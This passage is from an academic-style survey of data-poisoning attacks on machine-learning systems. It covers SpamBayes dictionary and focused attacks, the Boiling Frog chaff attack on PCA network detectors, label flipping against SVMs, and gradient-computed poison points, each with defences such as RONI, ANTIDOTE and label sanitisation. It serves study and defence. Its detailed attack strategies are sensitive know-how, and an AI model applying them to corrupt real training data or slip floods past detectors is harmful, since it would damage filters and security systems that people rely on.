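The figure of 1% of messages understates how much text the attack added, because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, an attack message containing a whole dictionary is enormous. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail put together, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. The Usenet attack therefore made up 86% of the words in the training set. Even at 1% of messages, it would have made up roughly three quarters. So few messages can have a large effect because SpamBayes counts how many messages contain each word, so a message with 90,000 words counts in full for every one of them. Graham-Cumming's attack needed many more messages, partly because each carried only one made-up word.

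### The focused attack

If the attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, the best attack message needs to contain only the words of that email. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. They assumed that the attacker has to guess the email's words and gets each one right with some fixed probability.

The main test used a training set of 5,000 messages, 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets, and 300 attack emails for each target. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, 60% of the targets changed class. Guessing a minority of the words can be enough because the scores of guessed words rise much more than the scores of missed words fall. In the worked example above, the guessed word's score rose from 0.09 to 0.68. The score of a similar word that the attacker missed would fall only from 0.091 to 0.089, because the extra spam slightly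 lowers the share of spam that contains it.

This test uses a higher poison fraction than the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues describe the 300 emails as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%. The two results together therefore do not show that an attacker with 1% of the training messages and 30% of the words can block 60% of targets.

Reports by the same group also differ considerably on how strong the focused attack is. With 100 attack emails, a 5,000-message training set and half of the words guessed, Nelson and colleagues got the target labeled spam or "unsure" 32% of the time. Barreno's dissertation, dated a month later, gives nearly 100% for what looks like the same setting. Barreno had made sure that each attack email's borrowed header correctly described the format of its body. That might explain part of the difference, since a filter that parses the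 body incorrectly doesn't learn the words in it. The 2010 test supports the higher figure. With about ten attack emails in 1,000 and half of the words guessed, only 5.8% of targets kept the label "legitimate". Another 71% became "unsure" and 23% became spam, so a user who checked the "unsure" folder would still have found most of the targets. When the attacker knew 90% of the words, 79% of the targets went to spam.

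### Rejecting harmful messages

The Dalhousie researchers had proposed treating as neutral any word that an attacker could guess. If the attacker guesses the whole dictionary, this would leave the filter with very little evidence for classifying messages. Nelson and colleagues instead proposed testing each message before training on it, a defence they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI).

RONI trains one small filter without the candidate message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on messages whose labels are known. If the candidate causes many more errors, RONI discards it. In the first test, the small filters trained on 20 messages, so a single extra email had a visible effect, and RONI averaged the results over five random samples. On a test set of 50 messages, every dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average,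 while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these numbers caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

This gap is narrow and comes from a small experiment. In the larger 2010 test, Barreno and colleagues used 100-message training samples and rejected any message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median for known mail. RONI still caught every dictionary email, but it also rejected 2.8% of ordinary legitimate messages and 3.1% of ordinary spam. It did much worse against focused attacks, removing only 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed 10% of the words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The table gives the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes still labeled as legitimate when 1% of the training messages were poisoned.

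| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Usenet dictionary | 47% | 95% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed (target emails only) | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI misses focused attacks because it measures damage to mail that the defender already has. An email from a dictionary attack affects the filtering of nearly all mail, but one from a focused attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet and may not resemble anything in the test sample.

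Without an attack, RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%, apparently because some ordinary messages make the filter less accurate when it trains on them. Training took about 100 times as long with RONI, although Barreno and colleagues hadn't tried to make their code fast. They worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because those examples look so different from earlier spam.

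Nelson and colleagues' other defence was to move the filter's thresholds. If an attack raises the scores of all mail, spam may still score higher than legitimate mail, so new thresholds could separate the two. They trained a filter on half of the training set and used its scores on the other half to set the thresholds. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam under a dictionary attack, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the messages. The user would have to sort most of the spam by hand, which is roughly what the indiscriminate attacker wanted.

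Justin Mason, one of the Dalhousie researchers, brought the paper to the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) wrote that the attack was very similar to the one from 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. He wondered how large the messages had to be, suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each one, and thought RONI might be worth implementing. A word limit would take much less computation than RONI and would target the dictionary attack's main weakness, its need for long messages, but it wouldn't stop a focused attack, whose messages can be short.

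It is hard to know whether anyone ever used these attacks for real. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) reproduces four real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks. None contains an advertisement, and three consist largely of rare words. That is consistent with poisoning, but a spammer might send such messages for other reasons, and four emails are weak evidence of a campaign.

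### Dragging a sphere

Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary traffic looks like, without needing examples of attacks, and flag whatever differs from it. An attacker can therefore try to shift what the detector treats as normal until it includes the attack. The simplest such detector is the sphere that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. Because the detector kept every point it had ever accepted, the number of attack points needed to move the sphere grew exponentially with the distance.

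Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, objected that no practical detector can work like this. Traffic changes over time, so a detector has to forget old data. They studied a version that holds a fixed number $n$ of points and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives. If the attacker supplies all the new points and puts each on the edge of the sphere, every one moves the centre by $1/n$ of a radius, and the steps no longer shrink. After $i$ attack points, the centre has moved by

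$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

radii. With 1,000 points in memory, the attacker needs 1,000 points to move the sphere by one radius and 5,000 to move it by five. Against a detector that never forgets, those figures are about 1,720 and 147,000.

The formula holds exactly if the detector removes a copy of the current average, and on average if it removes a random point. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attacker's progress was still linear when the detector removed the old point nearest to the new one, although this rule seems safer because it preserves the variety of the stored data. Progress got faster as the number of measured features increased, and with 100 features this detector was almost as easy to move as the others.

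An attacker usually has to share the network with honest users, and this changes the result completely. Suppose that a fraction $\nu$ of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest are honest points scattered around the original centre. Each attack point pushes the sphere outwards by $1/n$ of a radius, while each honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average, where $D$ is the distance it has already moved. The sphere stops when the two effects balance, at $\nu = (1-\nu)D$. The expected displacement therefore never exceeds

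$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the sphere by at most about 0.11 radii, however long the attack goes on. Moving the sphere by $D$ radii takes a share of at least $D/(1+D)$. This has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit on malicious errors because, in both cases, the attacker's share has to cancel the effect of the honest share.

Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and 69 attacks of 20 kinds, generated with a standard security-testing tool. One exploit against Microsoft's web server lay 0.179 radii outside the sphere, so in theory the attacker needed to control 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

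Across the 20 exploits, the attacker needed between about 5% and 15% of the traffic. These shares are low because all the exploits already lay close to the sphere, at most 0.18 radii away. On a busy site, even 5% of the traffic would be a lot for an outsider to supply. The guarantee also depends on honest traffic staying centred on the same place. The argument for forgetting old data assumes that this traffic drifts, and any drift may favour the attacker.

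### The Boiling Frog attack

Rubinstein, Nelson and other researchers at Berkeley and Intel worked on a more elaborate detector, meant for the backbone networks that carry internet traffic between cities. An attacker wants to send a denial-of-service flood across such a network without the operator noticing. The flood may be small compared with the traffic on any one link, so the detector analyzes traffic on all the links together.

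The detector relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data varies most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day, so a few directions describe most of the variation. The detector treats variation along these directions as normal, subtracts it from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if the squared size of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

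A network with two links shows how an attacker can exploit this. If both links have equally variable traffic and a correlation of 0.9, the main direction is the diagonal, along which both rise together. A surge on the second link alone points away from the diagonal, so half of its squared size ends up in the remainder. Before launching the surge, the attacker sends irregular bursts of useless traffic, called chaff, over the second link. If the detector trains on chaff that varies as much as the link's ordinary traffic did, the main direction tilts towards that link, and only about 26% of the surge's squared size ends up in the remainder.

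Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested variance injection on recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The detector retrained every week on 2,016 measurements taken five minutes apart. The attacker controlled one node and spent a week adding chaff, or junk traffic, along the route of the planned flood. In one version, the attacker chose at random when to add chaff. In a more effective version, the attacker monitored the link and added chaff only when traffic was already above average, which increases the variance more for the same amount of chaff.

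On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The traffic increases measure added volume, not the number of training items the attacker controls, so they can't be compared directly with the 1% of messages in the SpamBayes attack.

Attackers did better when they started with a little chaff and added more each week, which the researchers named the Boiling Frog attack. Before it retrains, the detector discards measurements that it flags as anomalous, which removes some of the chaff. The rest slightly distorts the model, so it accepts more of the next week's chaff. When the amount grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Nelson's dissertation compares growth rates from 1% to 15% a week. The slower schedules took many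 weeks to reach the same result but were harder to notice.

Kloft and Laskov's bound applies to an attacker who controls a constant share of the data, so it doesn't rule out the gradual success of the Boiling Frog attack, in which the attacker's contribution keeps growing. The Abilene detector also trained on only the latest week of traffic, so no older, cleaner traffic remained to offset the attacker's.

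PCA detectors were hard to tune even without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) reported in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that, on a week of ordinary traffic from Abilene and a European network, the results depended on how many directions the operator treated as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues found that treating more directions as normal did not stop their attack.

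### ANTIDOTE

As a defence, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed looking for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. Variance squares each value's distance from the average, so a few large bursts can dominate it. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their own median, so an attacker can no longer tilt the model with occasional huge bursts. If five values lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average squared distance is 11 and the median distance is 3. Changing the 5 to 50 raises the average squared distance to 506 but leaves the median distance at 3.

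ANTIDOTE also needed a new alarm threshold. The old one assumed that the remainders follow a bell curve, but they had more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. With the new directions, the old threshold would have flagged too much normal traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues based the new threshold on the Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

They compared the two detectors on all 144 routes through Abilene, considering missed floods and false alarms together because any detector can be tuned to reduce one by increasing the other. On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector. When chaff added 10% to the traffic, the original performed much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. As the chaff increased further, the original's performance approached random guessing.

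ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes well, whereas RONI protected a filter only against attacks with broad effects. But Rubinstein and colleagues had designed their chaff to inflate variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. Even their most powerful attacker, who could see future traffic and add chaff to any link, planned the attack against the original detector. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE would presumably try to shift the median instead, by adding less chaff to each of many more measurements.

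## Label flipping against support vector machines, 2011–2015

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. The attackers in the SpamBayes experiments, by contrast, wrote their own messages but couldn't choose the labels. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* traces label flipping to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011).

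An attacker can plausibly flip labels wherever outsiders supply them. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015; some online copies are dated 2022) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' reports. A spammer with an account can report spam as legitimate. Crowdsourced labelling creates a similar opportunity. Nearly all the early experiments attacked support vector machines (SVMs).

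### Margins, support vectors and C

An SVM gives each input $x$ a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero, so the boundary is where the score equals zero. If one straight boundary can separate the two classes, many others usually can too. Training selects the one with the widest margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training points on either side.

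If the negative training points are at −3, −2 and −1 and the positive ones are at 1, 2 and 3, the SVM puts the boundary at 0, with a margin from −1 to 1. The points at −1 and 1 are the support vectors. They alone determine the boundary, so deleting the other four points would not change the boundary or the margin.

Real classes overlap, so the SVM has to allow some violations of the margin. It minimises

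$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i))$$

where each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The first term favours a wide margin. The second adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for points on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows steadily as a point moves towards the wrong side. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. With a high $C$ the SVM tries to fit almost every label, and with a low $C$ it accepts more errors in return for a wider margin.

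$C$ also limits how much any one training point can matter. A trained SVM classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the training points, with weights $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Points outside the margin get a weight of zero. A function called the kernel scales each point's vote by its similarity to the new input. The linear kernel gives a straight boundary, while the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which treats similarity as fading with distance, allows a curved one.

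### Which label to flip

The best label to flip depends on how the model learns. A nearest-mean classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. On the six points above, the averages are −2 and 2, so the boundary is at 0. If the attacker relabels 3 as negative, the averages become −0.75 and 1.5, and the boundary moves to 0.375. Relabelling 1 instead gives averages of −1.25 and 2.5 and moves the boundary to 0.625. Relabelling 3 raises the negative average more, but it also lowers the positive average.

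In larger classes, the choice of point to relabel hardly affects how far this classifier's boundary moves. With 100 points in each class and the same averages, relabelling a point at 3 moves the boundary by 0.0197, and relabelling one at 1 moves it by 0.0199.

The choice of which labels to flip can matter a great deal for an SVM. Flipping the label of a point with a score of 0.2 raises its hinge loss from 0.8 to 1.2, which the SVM can easily tolerate. Flipping a point with a score of 5 raises its loss from 0 to 6, and tilting the boundary may then reduce the total loss. Flips far from the boundary therefore tend to do more damage, at least with a linear kernel. Six points are too few to show this. An SVM with a high $C$ would move its boundary to 1.5 if the attacker relabelled 1, because the classes would still be separable, but only to 0.5 if the attacker relabelled 3.

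### The 2011 attack and the kernel correction

Biggio and colleagues gave every training label a score and flipped the labels with the lowest ones. As Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later set it out, the score is

$$v_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{C} - \beta_1 s_i - \beta_2 q_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the point's weight in the SVM trained on clean data, $s_i$ measures how confidently that SVM classifies the point correctly, and $q_i$ measures how well the point's label agrees with a boundary drawn at random. Both $\beta$s are 0.1.

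The first two terms favour points that the SVM classifies easily and currently gives no weight. Once flipped, such a point violates the margin and gains weight. The random boundary coordinates the flips so that they push the SVM's own boundary to rotate in one direction. They do this because they all contradict the same random boundary, whereas the effects of evenly scattered flips would largely cancel out. The attacker tries many random boundaries and keeps the set of flips that causes the most test errors. Biggio and colleagues tried both random and deliberately chosen flips, and Goldblum and colleagues report that the chosen flips harmed even robustly trained learners.

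Biggio and colleagues also proposed a defence. During training, an SVM uses labels only in pairs, multiplying the product $y_i y_j$ by the similarity of the two points. If each label has an independent chance $\mu$ of being wrong, the product for two different points is on average $(1-2\mu)^2$ times its true value. A label times itself is always 1. For an assumed error rate of 10%, the defender therefore multiplies the similarity between different points by 0.64 and leaves each point's similarity to itself unchanged. This spreads the weights more evenly over the training set, so no small group of labels can dominate.

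The correction helped mainly when $C$ was high, because the limit that a low $C$ puts on the weights already has much the same effect.

A more basic problem is that attackers don't choose labels independently and at random. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) makes this objection and tests the correction on Moon, a synthetic set of 2,000 points in two crescents. There, the corrected RBF-kernel SVM was less accurate than an ordinary one both with clean labels (94.0% against 96.8%) and after an attacker had flipped 25% of the labels (69.3% against 71.7%).

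### Flipping as an optimisation problem

The scoring rule was a plausible guess about which labels matter. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, instead wrote down what the attacker actually wants. Of all the ways to change at most $L$ labels, the attacker wants the one that gives the trained SVM the greatest loss on test data:

$$\max_{z} \sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell(y, f_z(x)) \quad \text{where} \quad f_z = \arg\min_f \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \ell(z_i, f(x_i))\Big]$$

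Here $z$ is the altered list of labels, $T$ is the test set and $\ell$ is the hinge loss. Training the SVM is itself a minimisation, so this is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one that contains another.

Two label flips that do nothing alone may tilt the boundary together, so in principle the attacker has to train a new SVM for every possible combination of flips. There are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

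Their practical method, ALFA, solves an easier problem. It looks for labels that the original SVM would consider badly wrong but that a newly trained SVM fits well. An SVM that fits such labels must have moved a long way from the original. ALFA includes every training point twice, once with its true label and once with the opposite one, and divides a total weight of 1 between the two copies. Allowing fractional weights is the relaxation, since choosing whole flips is what makes the problem so hard. ALFA then alternates between two steps:

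1. With the SVM fixed, choose the weights that make the new SVM's loss as small as possible relative to the original SVM's loss, without exceeding the budget of flips. This is a linear program.
2. With the weights fixed, train a new SVM on the weighted copies. This is a quadratic program, like any SVM training.

Neither step can make the objective worse, and the process usually settles after five to ten rounds. In the first round there is no new SVM yet, so ALFA picks the points furthest from the boundary on the correct side. Later rounds account for how the SVM changes when labels are flipped. After the last round, the attacker flips the labels whose opposite copies have the most weight. The process took about three seconds for 300 training points. It may stop at a set of flips that is far from the best.

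In one synthetic example with 100 training points, 20 ALFA flips raised the error of an RBF-kernel SVM from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. For the main experiment, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert drew 200 training and 800 test examples from each of ten real datasets, with the two classes equally common. On many of the datasets, 20 flips (10% of the labels) raised the error of an RBF-kernel SVM to 50%, no better than guessing.

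They also measured how many labels each strategy had to flip to reach 50% error. The table shows their results averaged over the ten datasets, for 200 training examples.

| Labels flipped | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

Flipping the nearest labels was much less effective than flipping labels at random, as the hinge loss would suggest. Optimisation clearly helped against the RBF kernel but achieved almost nothing against the linear kernel, where ALFA needed fewer flips than the furthest-first rule on five datasets, more on four, and the same number on one. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's own figures for the linear kernel therefore don't support their claim that ALFA needed fewer flips with both kernels.

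The RBF results are also less dramatic than they look. On one dataset, covtype, ALFA reduced the SVM to guessing by flipping only 2.2% of the labels, or four or five of the 200. But randomly flipping 6.6%, about 13 labels, had the same effect, so the SVM was probably not much better than guessing before the attack. The experiment used $C = 1$ for every dataset instead of tuning it. Against the RBF kernel, the share of labels ALFA needed to flip also rose with the size of the training set, from an average of 8.0% with 100 examples to 11.0% with 200 and 12.6% with 300. That is an increase from 8 flips to about 38.

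### Stronger attacks on tuned SVMs

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues repeated the comparison with better-tuned SVMs, choosing both $C$ and the width of the RBF kernel by cross-validation. They used five real datasets with 500 training and 500 test examples. They tested ALFA, two new attacks, and an improved version of the 2011 heuristic.

One of the new attacks lets labels take any value between two limits, follows the gradient of the SVM's loss with respect to those values, and gradually flips the labels that changed most. The other, called correlated clusters, starts with single random flips, tries adding more random flips to each, and keeps the combinations that cause the most errors. It was often the most damaging attack but took far longer to run.

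With 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while the random, nearest-first and furthest-first rules barely reached 30%. This is stronger evidence than the 2012 results provided that carefully chosen flips can ruin an SVM that otherwise works well. It also suggests that an attacker needs to flip closer to 20% of the labels than 10%.

The furthest-first rule worked well against linear SVMs but poorly against RBF ones, probably because the RBF kernel's similarity fades with distance, so a wrong label deep inside one class affects only the area around it. In 2012 the same rule had beaten random flips against the RBF kernel on every dataset, and differences in kernel width may explain the discrepancy. In Bal and colleagues' test on Moon, flipping points far from the boundary cut the ordinary SVM's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, even though they argue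 that attackers should target the support vectors because outlying flips are easy to spot and have little effect on soft-margin SVMs.

Some theorists had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF to protect against corrupted data, because these kernels limit the effect of training points with extreme values. But label flipping involves no extreme values, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that it may distort a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

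All these attackers knew the full training set and the SVM's settings. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues left the study of attackers with less information to later work. Goldblum and colleagues report that in 2017 Zhao and co-workers used label flipping effectively against linear models, including SVMs and logistic regression, that they could not inspect.

### Finding the worst flips exactly

A heuristic attack gives only a lower bound on how much label flipping can harm an SVM, since a better attack might do more damage. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method for small training sets. It replaces the inner training problem with conditions that any fully trained SVM must meet, which turns the two nested problems into a single mixed-integer linear program, where some variables must be whole numbers.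 If a solver finishes, it either finds flips that change a given prediction or proves that none exist within the budget.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers one easy case, an SVM with $C$ so small that every training point has the maximum weight. Each label then makes a fixed contribution to a prediction, regardless of the other labels. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, −1 and −2. The total is 6, so the prediction is positive. Flipping the label that contributes 4 lowers the total by 8, to −2, and changes the prediction. The attacker can always find the smallest possible number of flips by sorting the contributions and flipping the largest until the sign changes.

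Finding the worst flips remains hard at ordinary values of $C$. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, modelled the whole training process of a linear SVM on 100 points. Their solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst flips only when the attacker had fewer than six. It would be far too slow for the search that Xiao, Xiao and Eckert abandoned, which was for the best 20 flips among 300.

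### Cleaning the labels

The main defence against these attacks was to correct suspicious labels before training. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) look up the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training point. If a large enough share of them have the same label, the point gets that label too. This should restore the original label of a flipped point far from the class boundary, because most of its neighbours have that label. Near the boundary, the procedure will also change some correct labels, but Paudice and colleagues expected this to do little harm because it would affect both classes roughly equally.

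To test the defence, they used a greedy attack. For every label it hasn't yet flipped, the attack trains a model with that label flipped. It then keeps the flip that causes the greatest loss on a validation set and repeats the process with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels means training 1,810 models, which is feasible for a small linear model.

Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with the same hinge loss as an SVM. They trained it on 100 examples at a time from each of three datasets: breast cancer diagnoses, spam, and handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. With 20% of the labels flipped and no defence, the error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 4.5 on spam and 6.0 on the digits. With their defence, which cleans the labels, the error on the cancer and spam data was about the same as without an attack, and the error on the digits was slightly higher.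 When there was no attack, the defence made the classifier slightly less accurate.

These are good results, but the test was rather favourable to the defence. The defender had 100 trusted examples for choosing $k$, as many as in the training set. The threshold for relabelling was 50%, which the more common label among the neighbours always reaches when there are two classes. In effect, the defender discarded all the given labels and trained on the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier. This works if that classifier is accurate on the data and the attacker's flips are scattered. An attacker who knew about the defence could flip a whole cluster of neighbouring points, so that each point's neighbours had the same wrong label and relabelling would not correct it. Paudice and colleagues leave attacks with coordinated points to future work.

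Bal and colleagues tested the same kind of cleaning under less favourable conditions. On Moon, it reduced accuracy on clean data from 96.8% to 88.1%. They also tested it on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, using numerical summaries of the reviews from the language model RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels flipped, an SVM trained on cleaned labels was 70.6% accurate, compared with about 86% for an SVM with no defence. Their own defence keeps flipping influential labels during training so that the SVM depends less on any of them. It reached 86.4% on the same test, barely better than no defence, but on Moon with 25% of labels flipped it was about five percentage points more accurate than the ordinary SVM.

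A different approach is to guarantee that a limited number of label flips can't change an individual prediction. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) built linear classifiers with such guarantees in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Randomised smoothing predicts the label that a classifier would choose most often if it were trained on many randomly altered versions of the training labels. If that label wins by a large enough margin, the guarantee holds whatever the attacker's strategy. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to an ordinary SVM.

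### Small, balanced, two-class data

The attacks from 2012 to 2018 used training sets of 100 to 500 examples, partly because the attacker had to retrain the model so often. ALFA had to flip a larger fraction of the labels as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, and it is unclear how far that trend continues. On IMDB, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the undefended SVM's performance by less than six percentage points. But Bal and colleagues chose those flips to harm RoBERTa, so an attack designed for the SVM might have done more damage.

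Tests on balanced classes don't reveal the attack that may require the fewest flipped labels, which is relabeling every example of a rare class. Suppose a malware detector trains on 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. An attacker who flips 1% of the labels can mark every malicious file as harmless and leave the detector with no examples of malware. The detector would then miss every malicious file, but its overall error on similar test data would be only about 1%. When each class makes up half of the training set, an attacker who can flip only a few labels cannot do this, and overall error is a reasonable measure of damage.

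With two classes, the attacker also has only one wrong label to choose from, but with ten there are nine, so the attacker has to decide which classes to confuse. In Khan and Abusager's ten-class MNIST test, a linear SVM lost 4.95 percentage points when 20% of the labels were wrong, but those flips were random, so little can be inferred from the result about optimised flips. The SVM attacks described here were also nearly all indiscriminate, whereas later researchers planted backdoors by changing labels alone.

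Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the attacker can flip any label in the training set. A dishonest annotator who labels 10% of the examples can flip only those labels, and many will be poor targets. To flip 10% of all the labels, the annotator would have to mislabel every example they handle, which even a simple check of their work should catch.

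## Poison points computed by optimisation, 2012–2018

An attacker who can only flip labels has to use the examples already in the training set. An attacker who can add examples may put them anywhere, and from 2012 researchers worked out how to calculate the most damaging places. Most of their attacks start from a bilevel problem like the one behind ALFA, with new points in place of flipped labels:

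$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, \hat w) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat w = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

$D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ the poison and $D_{val}$ the attacker's clean validation set. $\mathcal{L}$ is the learner's training objective, $\hat w$ the trained parameters, and $L$ the loss the attacker wants to raise.

An attacker can't try every possible poison point, since even a small greyscale image of a digit has 784 pixels. But if the attacker can calculate how moving a poison point slightly would change the trained model, they can keep moving the point in whichever direction does the most harm.

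### One point against an SVM

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov did this for SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. Their attack has four steps:

1. Copy a training example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus this point.
3. Calculate which small movement of the point would raise the validation loss fastest.
4. Move the point a short distance that way, retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

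The third step relies on the fact that a trained SVM's weights divide the training points into three groups. Points outside the margin have zero weight, points that violate it have the maximum weight $C$, and points exactly on it have weights in between. If the poison point moves by a tiny amount, no point changes group, so the points on the margin must stay exactly on it. The total weights of the two classes must also stay equal. These conditions are linear equations, and solving them gives the change in every weight and so the shift in the boundary.

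The prediction is valid only until some point changes group, so the attack takes many small steps. It can stall if the starting point lies too close to the class whose label it carries, because the point may end up outside the margin with a weight of zero, where moving it has no effect on the SVM. The validation loss has several peaks, so the attack may settle on a lower one. With a linear kernel there may be no peak, because the damage keeps growing as the point moves away from the data. Biggio and his co-authors therefore confined the point to a box, and in a two-dimensional test it ended up in a corner.

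They then attacked SVMs that distinguished two handwritten digits from MNIST (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0). Each SVM had a linear kernel and trained on 100 images. The attacker had 500 validation images, and the test set had about 2,000 images of each digit. In the example runs, a single poison image, about 1% of the training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The initial 2–5% already included the effect of adding the copied image with its flipped label, so the rise came from moving the point. The poison images came to look like blends of the two digits. The bottom of the 7 straightened like a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder like an 8, and a ring of noise appeared around the 4.

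As the attack added points one after another, the average error rose steadily with the poison fraction. The results varied a lot between runs, which Biggio and his co-authors put down to the small datasets. The example runs therefore show how much a well-placed point can raise the error, but they are a poor guide to the usual effect of one point.

The calculation also requires the victim's training data, because it uses the weights of the clean points on the margin. The paper suggests using surrogate data instead, but doesn't test this. With only 100 training images, a different sample could easily have different support vectors, so a point computed on one sample might do much less damage on another. The attacker must also control the poison point's label, which the paper calls an important practical limitation. A person asked to label the altered 7 might well reject the label "1". For email,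 the attacker also has to write a real message that has the computed features.

### Training-set attacks as hostile teaching

Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu put such attacks in a more general form in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (2015). In machine teaching, the reverse of machine learning, a teacher starts with the model they want and looks for a training set, preferably a small one, that leads a learner to it. In a training-set attack, the attacker is the teacher. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) states the attacker's task as finding a small change to the original training set after which the trained model meets some condition, such as giving a chosen test item a chosen label. The attacker might instead want a regression to show no trend.

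Mei and Zhu replaced the inner training problem with its optimality conditions. If the learner's objective is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), its gradient is zero exactly at its minima. The requirement that the parameters result from training then becomes an equation that the attacker can solve or differentiate.

A regression with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose a developer has 100 honest measurements, half at $x=1, y=1$ and half at $x=-1, y=-1$, and fits a line through the origin by least squares. Setting the gradient to zero gives a slope of $\sum xy / \sum x^2$, which is 1. If an attacker adds one point $(x_c, y_c)$, the slope becomes

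$$\hat w = \frac{100 + x_c y_c}{100 + x_c^2}$$

The inner problem has disappeared, so the attacker can solve for the poison point directly. The slope is zero when $x_c y_c = -100$, so a single point at $x=10, y=-10$, which makes up 1% of the data, completely hides the trend.

Most learners have no such formula for their parameters, but the attacker can still differentiate the optimality conditions. This gives the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison point's position:

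$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

Reading from the right, $\nabla_w L$ is how the validation loss changes with the model's parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, and it is large in directions where the training data barely constrains the parameters. The left factor is how the poison point's pull on the parameters changes as the point moves. Poison does the most damage when it pulls the parameters in a direction that affects validation loss and that the clean data barely constrains.

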